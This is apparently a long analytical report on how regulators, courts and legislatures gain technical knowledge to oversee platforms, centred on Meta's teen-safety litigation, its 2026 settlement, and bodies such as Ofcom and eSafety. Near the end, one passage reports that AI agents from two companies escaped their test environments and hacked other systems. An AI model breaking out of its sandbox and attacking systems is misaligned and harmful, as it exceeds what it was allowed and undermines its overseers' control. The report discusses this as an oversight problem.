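Test results can be out of date within months. The fault that let strangers message teenagers was present in March 2025 but was apparently gone when Fairplay published its report in September. In the New Mexico case, Meta's lawyer Daniel Dorris raised this problem with Brian Levine, an expert witness for the state, suggesting that Teen Accounts could have been a dramatic improvement since the state sued in 2023. Levine replied that Meta should then find it easy to obey a court order to keep them. Without an order, he said, Meta could change its protections whenever it wanted (Hughes (2026), in *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM*).

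The judge agreed that Meta had made significant improvements during the case. He ordered it not to weaken the required protections for five years unless the state or the court agreed. Levine had also proposed that an independent organisation test Meta's age checks every year and publish the results, but the judge did not order this. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, because he found the state's account of what the monitor would measure extremely vague. He tried instead to write "objective, identifiable requirements", several of which an outsider with a few phones could test, at least in part.

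| What the judgment requires for under-18s in New Mexico | What test accounts could show | What would take Meta's own records |
|---|---|---|
| No messages from adults they aren't connected to | Whether a message gets through | How many got through to real teenagers |
| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with some exceptions | Whether the phone stays quiet | Whether this also holds for teenagers who claim to be adults |
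| Like counts hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | What a new account displays | How many parents have agreed |
| Human review within 48 hours of reports of child sexual exploitation | When a reply arrives, if one does | Whether a person reviewed the report |

A company may also fix only the faults that testers publish. Suppose an app has 40 faults, testers find 10, and the company fixes those. If the testers repeat the same checks, they will find nothing wrong, although 30 faults remain. Testers can reduce this risk by adding new checks each time and keeping them secret until they have finished. The company would then have to look for faults itself, which it is better placed to do than the testers are.

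Test accounts also differ from children's accounts in ways that affect what the software shows. Béjar's were at most a few weeks old when he and his colleagues tested them. A real 13-year-old may have used her account for a year, giving the recommender system far more data about what holds her attention, so her feed could be much better or much worse than a new account's.

Published tests can partly make up for a parent's unfamiliarity with a service. A father who reads that one setting works and another doesn't needn't find this out himself, but he still won't know what his daughter watches, or whether she has a second account where none of the settings apply. Regulators learn what the product does from a source other than its provider.

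Neither gains much technical knowledge. Nine of the red-graded features never appeared during Béjar's tests, and from outside he and his colleagues could only infer that Meta had discontinued them. Fairplay's report therefore lists questions for regulators with the power to demand answers. Test results can also show a regulator what a company has left out. Once a regulator knows that strangers could message teenagers in March 2025, it can ask Meta when the fault began, how many teenagers received such messages, and who at the company knew.

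## Court records and whistleblowers: what companies knew and overseers did not

Evidence of what a company knew about a harm is usually in its own records, such as emails and slides, and surveys and test accounts can't provide it. Outsiders see those records mainly when an employee discloses them or somebody sues. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The records tend to come out years later, though, and lawyers often choose which ones a court sees.

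### How long the knowledge took to get out

In May 2021, 44 attorneys general, the officials who enforce consumer protection law in the American states, urged Facebook (now Meta) to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). They had the power to sue the company but couldn't see its research. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, made some of that research public that autumn. The *Wall Street Journal* began reporting on the documents in September, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. In some of the research, teenage girls had said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

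Arturo Béjar, who later helped to test Instagram's safety tools, first raised the alarm inside Meta. Rachel Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman who sued Meta and Google, described his sworn evidence to the Senate in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026). According to Lanier, Béjar said he took data showing harm at "staggering rates" to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and got no response. Béjar went to a Senate subcommittee himself in November 2023, after a large group of states had sued Meta in federal court on 24 October.

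Haugen and Béjar were unusually useful as third parties raising an alarm because they had seen data on millions of users, whereas a mother who complains about Instagram knows about one child. Haugen also brought documents, so senators didn't have to rely only on her word.

The table shows how long it took for a jury to learn some of what Meta knew. The first three rows come from Lanier's account of the trial in Los Angeles, and the last from the states' trial in Oakland. Some of this material had appeared earlier in court filings, so the public may have learned of it before the jurors did.

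| What people at Meta knew | When they knew it | When a jury heard it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than four million children under 13 were on Instagram | 2015 | Early 2026 | About 11 years |
| The company had no way of enforcing its minimum age | February 2020 | Early 2026 | About 6 years |
| A vice-president thought cosmetic-surgery filters endangered girls | May 2020 | Early 2026 | Nearly 6 years |
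| Very few teenagers turned on a tool for limiting their use | About 2021 | August 2026 | More than 4 years |

The sender of the email in the second row called the company's position on under-13s "just indefensible" because the company banned them but couldn't keep them out. The product teams had objected to making enforcement a priority, and the sender warned that unless leadership insisted, the teams wouldn't do the work "until we're legally required to do it". That warning would have been useful to anyone drafting an age-limit law in 2020. COPPA gave Meta little reason to hurry, since its consent rule covered only the children Meta knew about.

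The vice-president in the third row, who was in charge of product design, wrote to Zuckerberg to oppose lifting a temporary ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. One of her daughters had been in hospital twice, partly for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. She admitted that this might bias her, but said it also gave her first-hand knowledge that most of the people deciding lacked. She warned that hard data proving harm might not arrive for many years, if ever. Meta lifted the ban. She had technical knowledge and a parent's judgement of harm, but the decision wasn't hers to make. The attorneys general, who had legal power, didn't know the argument was happening.

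An overseer who gets figures from a company may still get the wrong ones. In August 2026 Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies found harmful experiences to be much more common among young users than the company acknowledged in public (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). Two accurate figures can differ widely if they measure different things. Suppose that 5 out of every 10,000 posts people view break a platform's rules. A girl who views 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and if the rule-breaking posts turn up at random, she has about a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The company could truthfully report a rate of 0.05 per cent while a survey found, also correctly, that about half of such girls had seen a rule-breaking post that week.

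### "Take a Break"

Instagram's Take a Break feature shows teenagers a message suggesting a pause once they have used the app for a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced it in a blog post on 7 December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress about social media and young people. The post reported that in early tests, more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, but didn't give the number who had set them.

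The figure came out in August 2026, more than four years after Mosseri published the post, when the states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used the feature. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, asked Mosseri whether parents at the time could have known that only 1 or 2 per cent of teenagers would use it. Mosseri agreed that they couldn't, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure (Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026)).

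If both figures held at the same time, then out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 set a reminder and at least 16 of them kept it. The 90 per cent figure would also be true if 900 had set one. It suggests that the reminders didn't annoy the few who wanted them, but a parent could easily take it to mean that the feature was popular.

A senator could have exposed the gap at the hearing the next day by asking what share of all teenagers in the tests had turned the reminders on. Asking that takes no technical knowledge, only the habit of checking which group a percentage describes. But somebody has to notice that a figure is missing, and a father who reads that 90 per cent of teenagers keep a feature on may not realise that the company has left anything out.

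Besides the 1.8 per cent figure, a regulator would want to know how often teenagers close the app when the message appears, and whether they then spend less time on it or come back ten minutes later.

Quiet Mode, a 2023 tool that silences notifications, did somewhat better, with 8.7 per cent uptake. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified that the setting was hard to find and that leadership didn't approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning such features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. If he was right, leadership objected to the default because it would have led people to use the app less.

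In late 2024 Meta turned on Take a Break reminders by default for all teenagers' accounts. Before the change, a girl whose father did nothing would almost certainly not have had them. Afterwards, if she had registered as a teenager, she had them unless somebody switched them off, even if her father had never heard of the feature. She can still ignore the reminders, though. The European Commission complained of a similar weakness in TikTok's time limits, which it said users could dismiss too easily.

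Mosseri argued that the new default made the low early uptake "entirely moot". That is a fair answer for a parent in 2025, but it doesn't help one who relied on the feature in 2022, and Slothouber pointed out that Meta made the change only after the states had sued. Mosseri also said that the notifications had helped, though less than he had hoped, and that Take a Break was one of many features because problems like this have no "silver bullets". He objected to lawyers and reporters "taking small bits from much larger documents". That objection has some merit in general, but Meta had done the same when it published the flattering part of its own test results.

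Some senior people at Meta may not have known the figures. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, testified that he was unaware of them, which appeared to stun the judge. In messages, product designers preparing a presentation for Mosseri discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to restrict the data he would see, to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known about this and thought the designers would have wanted to be sure their information was accurate. An executive who doesn't see a figure can truthfully say he didn't know it, but he also can't act on it.

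Mosseri also couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenagers' accounts with parental controls turned on. That would be a good figure to ask for next.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were. The state had accused Meta of failing to protect young users from predators, partly on the evidence of decoy accounts. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, half compensatory and half punitive, to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had sued over depression and anxiety. Meta had to pay 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google, which owns YouTube, had to pay the rest (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

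The two juries had to answer different questions. Jurors in New Mexico could compare what Meta told the public with what its employees told one another, which takes patience but not much expertise. Jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube was a substantial factor in one girl's illness, and whether the companies' negligence and the design of their apps were to blame. Her lawyers focused on design features, including infinite scroll, constant notifications and beauty filters, because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

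The companies replied that Kaley's medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. Even a psychiatrist who had read every study of teenagers and social media would have struggled to determine whether Instagram had caused them. A study can show an average effect without showing what happened to a particular girl, and nobody can observe how Kaley's childhood would have gone without Instagram.

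After the verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In New Mexico, a second phase of the case, heard by a judge, brought the state's total to $942 million, including money to repair the harm, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

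Meta can easily afford $4.2 million, but Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. It was tied to about 2,000 others. If each of those ended in a $6 million award, the companies would owe $12 billion. That figure is only an illustration, since many of the claims will presumably fail or settle for less, but it explains why a small verdict can change a company's calculations, as the theory of liability would predict.

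### The settlement of August 2026

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August and was due to last until early autumn, but it ended in its second week with a settlement. Meta and 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, announced the settlement on 26 August. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the settlement at 6 a.m. and entered it as a court judgment later that day, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

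The judge approved the settlement quickly but, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), lawyers and technical experts for all the parties had been discussing one for more than two years. State governments employ few people who can judge how well software estimates a teenager's age, so hired experts probably mattered a good deal.

The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) that Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion because it included a separate agreement with Texas. About 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums, which gives the states a financial reason to pursue these competitors.

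The main default limits are two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta has committed to them for five years. If its competitors sign up, the commitment extends to ten years, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Messaging stays available throughout.

Meta must also get better at detecting teenagers who claim to be adults. *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, an analysis by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, reports that the agreement sets maximum error rates. Meta's own methods may misclassify up to 7 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 as adults in the first year and up to 5 per cent in the second, and those users could lose the teenage protections. These rates exclude users who trick the check, for example by borrowing an older friend's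 face, so the true numbers could be higher.

An independent auditor will test whether Meta complies with the settlement. The auditor can demand internal documents, raw data and access to staff, and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The settling states appoint a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices to receive the auditor's reports. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that whistleblowers and others see the auditor as key to the deal, and that New Mexico failed to get comparable enforcement in its court order.

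For the states, the auditor closes much of the gap in technical knowledge and awareness, because it can look for more findings like the 1.8 per cent figure without waiting for a lawsuit. But it reports annually for five years, while most of the terms last ten. It also has no right to legally privileged material, such as lawyers' confidential advice, so a company could try to shield awkward research by involving its lawyers early. California's announcement says that Meta will "bring on" the auditor but not who will choose it. That affects how far the states should trust it, because an auditor that is chosen by Meta and hopes for more work from similar companies has the conflict of interest that Laux described.

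None of this has produced results yet. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta has six months from the judgment to make the product changes, so its deadline is about the end of February 2027.

### Which terms work without an informed parent

The table shows what would change for the 13-year-old if Meta knows she is a teenager, even if her father never reads about the settlement.

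| Term | If her father does nothing | What he can do if he knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | It applies | Lift it |
| Night block | It applies | Lift it |
| No notifications at night or in school hours, with some exceptions | It applies | Lift it |
| Hidden like counts | It applies | Show them |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | It applies | Nothing |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | No change unless she chooses it | Require it |
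| Videos that don't start by themselves | No change unless she chooses it | Require it |
| Alerts about second accounts and suspicious contacts | He gets none | Set up supervision and read them |

The first five protect his daughter without any effort from him. Until now she could spend four hours a day on Instagram without mentioning it, but the daily limit means she has to ask him for more than two. If she asks, he learns that she wants more time and can ask why, even if he has never opened the app.

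Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. An absent parent is less of a problem for the time limit than for most parental controls, because the limit stays on. But a 17-year-old with no parent available to lift it may be stuck with a rule that doesn't suit her. Two hours is also a proxy that doesn't distinguish between watching football clips and watching diet videos.

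Meta's settlement leaves the recommender system on unless someone opts out. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a missed opportunity, because few users change their default settings (Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The Take a Break feature is a good reason to share her pessimism. She also doubted the chronological feed that Meta must offer as an alternative, because users dislike such feeds and may be no better off with them. Making it the default might therefore not have helped much, and she would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people they see.

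Meta employees had discussed the same issue on the day the states sued. In an internal chat that Lanier quotes, one wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing" how much teenagers use the app, as it did for everyone else, and that this was "the thing we're being told we cannot do". Another said that nobody was asking the company to build 30 tools. The settlement requires several more tools and limits how long the algorithm can run each day, but leaves the algorithm in place by default.

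### What lawyers select and settlements leave out

The privacy group EPIC noted that the states relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained through discovery. Lawyers search such material for whatever helps their side. If employees wrote a million messages about teenagers and only 1 in 10,000 was callous, the lawyers would still have 100 callous messages to show a jury. Such exhibits are therefore weak evidence of how most people at a company think, but much better evidence that the company had a particular figure on a particular date.

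Lawyers also choose how to describe what they find. Lanier told senators about Meta staff who wanted to test sign-up screens with colours that would steer users towards saying they were 13. In an email, colleagues recommended rejecting the designs as "too far from neutral", partly because the designs would weaken the company's claim that its age check protected anyone. Lanier took this as proof that they cared about legal exposure and not about children. He may be right, but they also opposed a bad design, and a lawyer for Meta could have used the same email to show that its internal checks worked.

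Another of Lanier's exhibits includes the finding that eighth graders who use social media for ten or more hours a week are 56 per cent more likely to be unhappy. The psychologist Jean Twenge had published the same figure in *The Atlantic* in 2017, so overseers could have found it without a lawsuit. The figure is only a correlation, and its presence in a company's files doesn't make it stronger evidence.

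Discovery can also discourage companies from measuring harms, because the results can be used against them in later lawsuits. The lawyers' advice about Mosseri's presentation suggests that this risk is real. Overseers can counter it by requiring companies to measure harms. The settlement goes some way towards this, since Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers see potentially harmful material and, with users' consent, share data with an independent research foundation.

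A settlement ends the release of evidence to the public. Zuckerberg was due to testify in Oakland but never did, and the court cancelled a September deadline for filing exhibits, according to ComplexDiscovery. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media welcomed many of the terms but told Jackson she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when. In a separate federal case, Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok all settled with a Kentucky school district before a trial due in June. The next such trial is scheduled for February 2027. In Oakland the states gave up further public testimony to get families more protection, through defaults and an auditor that reports to the states.

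Jurors also know less than the companies they judge. In some ways a trial suits them well, because it resembles the debate experiments but gives them far more time; the Los Angeles jury listened for five weeks. But the lawyers they hear from are also skilled performers. Kaley's lead lawyer held up a jar of M&Ms, each standing for a billion dollars of the companies' worth, and told the jury to talk to Meta "in Meta money". One juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies "to feel it", while the foreman said that they had stuck to the law. Nobody can tell from the verdict alone how much the evidence influenced the jury and how much the performance did.

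Lawsuits also come after the harm. Kaley started using YouTube at 6, and the jury decided her case when she was 20. For other children, the value of her case depends on whether the prospect of paying makes companies act sooner. Meta's record is mixed. It introduced Teen Accounts, with Take a Break on by default, a year after the states sued and before any court had ordered it to, though it was also under pressure from new laws and bad publicity. But a 2023 slide deck that Fogu co-wrote about how Meta responds to regulation included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing that slide. The settlement will cost Meta about three months' profit, spread over ten years, or 2.5 per cent of its profit in that time if profits stay level.

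## Case histories: legislatures and regulators that built or lost expertise

An overseer can learn about a technology from outside, through lawsuits and test accounts. It can also employ people who understand the technology, as several legislatures and regulators have tried to do. The cases below describe what expertise each body had, where it came from, what the body could then do, and what it still missed.

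A few case histories can show that an arrangement is possible or reveal an obstacle that nobody planned for, but they can't show how much expertise helps on average. Governments tend to hire experts when a problem is already growing, so a body with many experts may have worse results than a body with none.

### Congress's own technologists

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress already had two agencies that supplied information. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* describes one as mainly evaluating existing programmes, the other as giving quick answers, and OTA's own studies as longer and more technical. OTA had no authority over companies, and the committees it advised could ignore its advice.

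The office also depended on legislators for its agenda. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to choose broad subjects himself, but the members of Congress on its board resented this, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. That probably helped the office survive, but an adviser who answers only the questions legislators ask is less likely to warn them about something they haven't thought of.

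After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders proposed closing the Office of Technology Assessment to save money. They argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties, as *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records. According to the Congressional Research Service, a central complaint of critics was that the office duplicated work that other agencies, the National Academies or universities could do. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress cut off its funding but did not repeal the law that established it, so a later Congress could reopen it by restoring the money.

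There is little evidence of how the closure affected Congress's decisions, partly because Congress was losing other expertise too. Between 1985 and the late 2010s it cut the Congressional Research Service by 29 per cent, the Government Accountability Office by 41 per cent and the staff of House committees by half, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). If Congress has made worse laws about technology since 1995, any of these cuts could be responsible. The cuts also weaken the argument about duplication, since Congress shrank the agencies that were supposed to take over.

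Some of the work resumed elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office has carried out technology assessments since 2002, at first as pilots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) recommends keeping that team and reviving the OTA alongside it, with different specialisms. That recommendation is a judgement about what Congress needs, not a measure of what it lost. A better test of the loss would compare laws on subjects the OTA had studied with laws on similar subjects it hadn't.

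### "Senator, we run ads"

People who regret the closure often cite Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business when its users don't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied, and the exchange became a standard joke about legislators who don't understand the internet.

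Hatch's exchange with Zuckerberg is weak evidence that losing the OTA hurt Congress's questioning. Hatch had just asked whether Facebook would always have a free version, so he may have been leading Zuckerberg towards a point about advertising rather than asking for information. Each of the 44 senators also had only five minutes, and even an engineer would struggle to pursue an evasive answer in that time. One of the most effective questions, from Senator Dick Durbin, needed no technical knowledge. He asked Zuckerberg to name the hotel where he had stayed the night before, and Zuckerberg declined, which made Durbin's point about privacy. The OTA wrote long studies for committees, so its survival might not have changed what senators asked on television.

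### Whether hearings change anything

A hearing can be useful even if the legislators learn little, provided the witness then fixes the problem. Ban and Hill (2025) tested this on US federal agencies in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*. They measured improper payments, which both parties want to reduce and which can be compared across agencies. An improper payment is one that an agency shouldn't have made, or that it made in the wrong amount, such as a tax refund paid without the required checks. Improper payments totaled $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year.

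Ban and Hill recorded what share of each agency's payments were improper from 2000 to 2021, and when the agency sent a witness to a hearing on improper payments. Their model compares each agency with its own average and with other agencies in the same year, so neither an agency that is always careless nor a recession that affects all agencies can distort the result. A change at a single agency, such as new accounting software installed after its hearing, could still distort it.

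After a hearing, the rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and by 0.17 points for individual programmes. Ban and Hill call this small because, after two decades of hearings and five laws, the average programme's rate was 5.9 per cent in 2021, up from 4.0 per cent in 2005.

That may slightly understate the hearings' effect, because yearly falls add up. Five years at 0.17 points comes to 0.85 points, about a seventh of the 2021 rate. When Ban and Hill looked instead for a single lasting drop after a hearing, they estimated it at 1.5 points. But when they avoided comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings, their results were imprecise and showed no sign of a substantial effect. Their data are compatible with a modest benefit or with hardly any.

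In the year of the hearing, the agencies' measured rate was about 0.6 points higher, though this could be chance. Ban and Hill suspect that agencies look harder for mistakes after Congress has questioned them. A social media platform that started counting harmful messages properly would also report a rise. Punishing it for that would discourage measurement, as lawsuits can.

Improper payments are also easier to oversee than most subjects, because Congress agrees on what it wants and auditors quantify the problem. Congress has no agreed goal or comparable measure for recommender systems. The study doesn't compare committees with and without technical advisers, so it can't show whether better-informed questions would have achieved more.

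### Three regulators of online platforms

Regulators can compel answers and impose penalties. The table compares Ofcom, eSafety and the European Commission. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services. Ofcom's staff numbers come from its *Freedom of Information request* (2025) and from Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025), which reproduces a minister's written answer. Its budget figure comes from its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

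| | Ofcom | eSafety | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 283 people in its online safety group in November 2025, against 189 full-time posts in 2023/24 | Specialist staff, whose Commissioner wants regulators to have more technical capability | European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a scientific unit opened in Seville in 2023 |
| Money | £72.6 million for online safety in 2025/26, up from £41.6 million in 2022/23 | A$42.5 million a year in base funding, set in 2023 | A fee on the largest services, capped at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income |
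| Power to demand information | Formal requests, and remote viewing of tests of algorithms | Compulsory notices | Formal requests, inspections, and explanations of algorithms |
| One result | A £700,000 fine on a pornography provider, which added age checks | A A$610,500 fine on X in 2023 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material | A €120 million fine on X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers |

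The budgets aren't strictly comparable because each covers different duties. Even for Ofcom alone, the figures differ. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) gives projected spending of £92 million for 2025/26, well above the budget line.

Ofcom started hiring for online safety before it had powers to enforce the new rules. It spent more than £40 million on this work in 2022/23, before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its first enforcement powers under the Act took effect in March 2025. Ofcom counts more than 100 technology experts across the whole organisation, about 60 of them in AI.

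These experts let Ofcom check some claims for itself. For example, Ofcom (2026) describes an in-house experiment on watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated. Staff tested to what extent someone could remove common types, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to recommend them. Without engineers, Ofcom would have had to rely on the companies that make the watermarks. Ofcom can also watch a company test its own algorithm, which outsiders with test accounts can't do.

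But more than 100,000 services fall under the Act, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026). That is about 350 for each person in the online safety group, so Ofcom has to choose where to look. It has mostly chosen small, risky services, and its biggest difficulty there has been collecting fines, which has little to do with expertise. In a letter to a House of Lords committee in October, Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, or about 2 per cent of the total.

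Ofcom is still pursuing the rest, but many of these companies are abroad and have no assets in Britain. Some have deliberately registered where they have to disclose little about themselves. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's income or block it, but not merely because it hasn't paid a fine. A site that adds age checks or shuts out British users can therefore leave the fine unpaid without risking a block. That may still be a good outcome for the children the law protects. When Ofcom (2026) announced the fine on the provider in the table, it also said the provider had introduced age checks.

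The same provider had to pay another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. In a similar case described in its annual report, Ofcom fined Kick Online Entertainment £800,000 for failings in its age checks and £30,000 for not answering questions, plus £200 a day for up to 60 days. Not answering could therefore cost the company at most £42,000, about a twentieth of the main fine. A company whose answers would reveal something worse might reasonably prefer to pay. Silence didn't help much in these cases, because anyone can visit a pornography site and see whether it checks ages. It would help far more if the regulator were asking what a company's recommender system shows to 13-year-olds, which is harder to check from outside.

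Ofcom's fines on pornography sites are thus a poor test of what its experts can do, but its investigation of Meta should be a better one. On 6 October, Ofcom began examining whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). To decide that, Ofcom's staff need to know which risks a competent engineer would have foreseen. Meta also has assets in Britain, so it would find a fine harder to avoid.

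Australia's regulator, eSafety, has had to fight for answers from X, formerly Twitter. X argued that it didn't have to answer a notice sent to Twitter before the two companies merged, but the Federal Court rejected this in 2024. A bill announced in June 2026 would let eSafety demand documents including board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). Similar internal emails took years to reach a jury in the American lawsuits against Meta.

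In November, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called for regulators to develop the technical skill to examine platforms and AI systems independently, because company assurances can't establish whether safeguards work (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). She is leaving after ten years, and Australia may replace the single commissioner with a committee (McConvey, 2026, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*). A committee might make the office less dependent on one person's knowledge, but its new members would have to learn what she knows.

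The EU has gone furthest in giving outside researchers access to platform data. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request data from very large platforms to study risks such as harm to minors, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). This lets a regulator benefit from expertise it doesn't employ. A university team could check whether a feed starts showing more extreme dieting content while the Commission's staff work on something else.

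Britain has taken only preliminary steps toward giving independent researchers systematic access to platforms' data. UKRI (2026), the national research funder, notes that Ofcom's powers to demand information aren't designed to provide such access. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* examined how to improve access, and a 2025 law allows but does not require the government to create a scheme for it. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government hadn't yet published a consultation on the rules (Parallel Parliament). In Australia, eSafety's evaluation of the age limit relies on surveys of families, which can't provide the information contained in the platforms' own logs.

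### Getting inside an AI company

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It recruited staff from the companies whose models it examines. Geoffrey Irving, an early senior recruit, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was one of the three researchers who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI.

With these people the institute can measure abilities that most officials couldn't define. It found that in 2023 AI models could complete only cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, but by 2025 they could complete tasks that typically require ten years. It also assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused widespread concern in 2026. Ofcom then worked with the institute and Britain's cybersecurity agency to explain the implications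 to the industries it regulates. Ofcom's telecoms staff could use the institute's expertise and didn't have to repeat the tests.

The government set up the institute with no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It tests only what companies allow, and a company that dislikes its findings can cooperate less next time. Its main influence comes from publishing results and advising bodies that have legal powers.

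Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The companies had disclosed these incidents themselves. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, and if they are right, the Commission could have no authority over the incidents even if its inspectors understood what went wrong.

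The United States is relying on outside auditors. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December, under voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. So the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors will presumably apply, and a company might favour an auditor that expects to interpret the standards leniently.

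### Experts from the industry they examine

Most people who understand recommender systems or advanced AI models have worked for a company that builds them, so a regulator that wants such people usually has to hire from the industry. Critics worry that these hires will bring the industry's outlook with them. Ofcom's early online safety leaders included Gill Whitehead from Google, Sachin Jogia from Amazon and Jessica Zucker from Meta, according to Bloomberg's *UK Internet Watchdog Increasingly Led by Ex-Big Tech Executives* (2022).

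The worry can be justified even if nobody is corrupt. Someone who has spent ten years at a platform may sincerely believe that it can't switch off personalised recommendations for teenagers, because everyone there believed it. A colleague who has never worked there can't easily tell whether this is a technical limit or a business preference. Some staff may also avoid making enemies in the industry because they hope to return to it, since salaries are higher there.

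But a list of former employers isn't evidence that these people made lenient decisions. A researcher would have to compare similar cases handled by staff with and without an industry background. Industry experience can also make someone a more effective critic. Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could tell the Senate what to look for because they had worked at Facebook. Most former employees never testify against the company, but these two show that people don't always keep their employer's outlook.

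A regulator can hire people with opposing outlooks. In TechRadar's *Ofcom kicks off hiring spree to help enforce new online safety acts*, an Ofcom spokesperson mentioned recruits from the NSPCC, a British children's charity, and from Meta, Google and Amazon. Someone from a children's charity may overestimate a danger that an engineer underestimates, and a manager who hears both is more likely to notice what each leaves out. Ofcom also takes evidence from charities and the police, according to its *Making life safer online*, and since January 2026 it has accepted "super-complaints", which are concerns raised by organisations that represent users or the public.

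Rotating inspectors between companies gives them less time to become loyal to one, but they lose some expertise, as Laux acknowledged for auditors. Suppose an inspector needs six months to learn how a company's systems work. If inspectors move every two years, they spend a quarter of their time learning, compared with a tenth if they move every five years.

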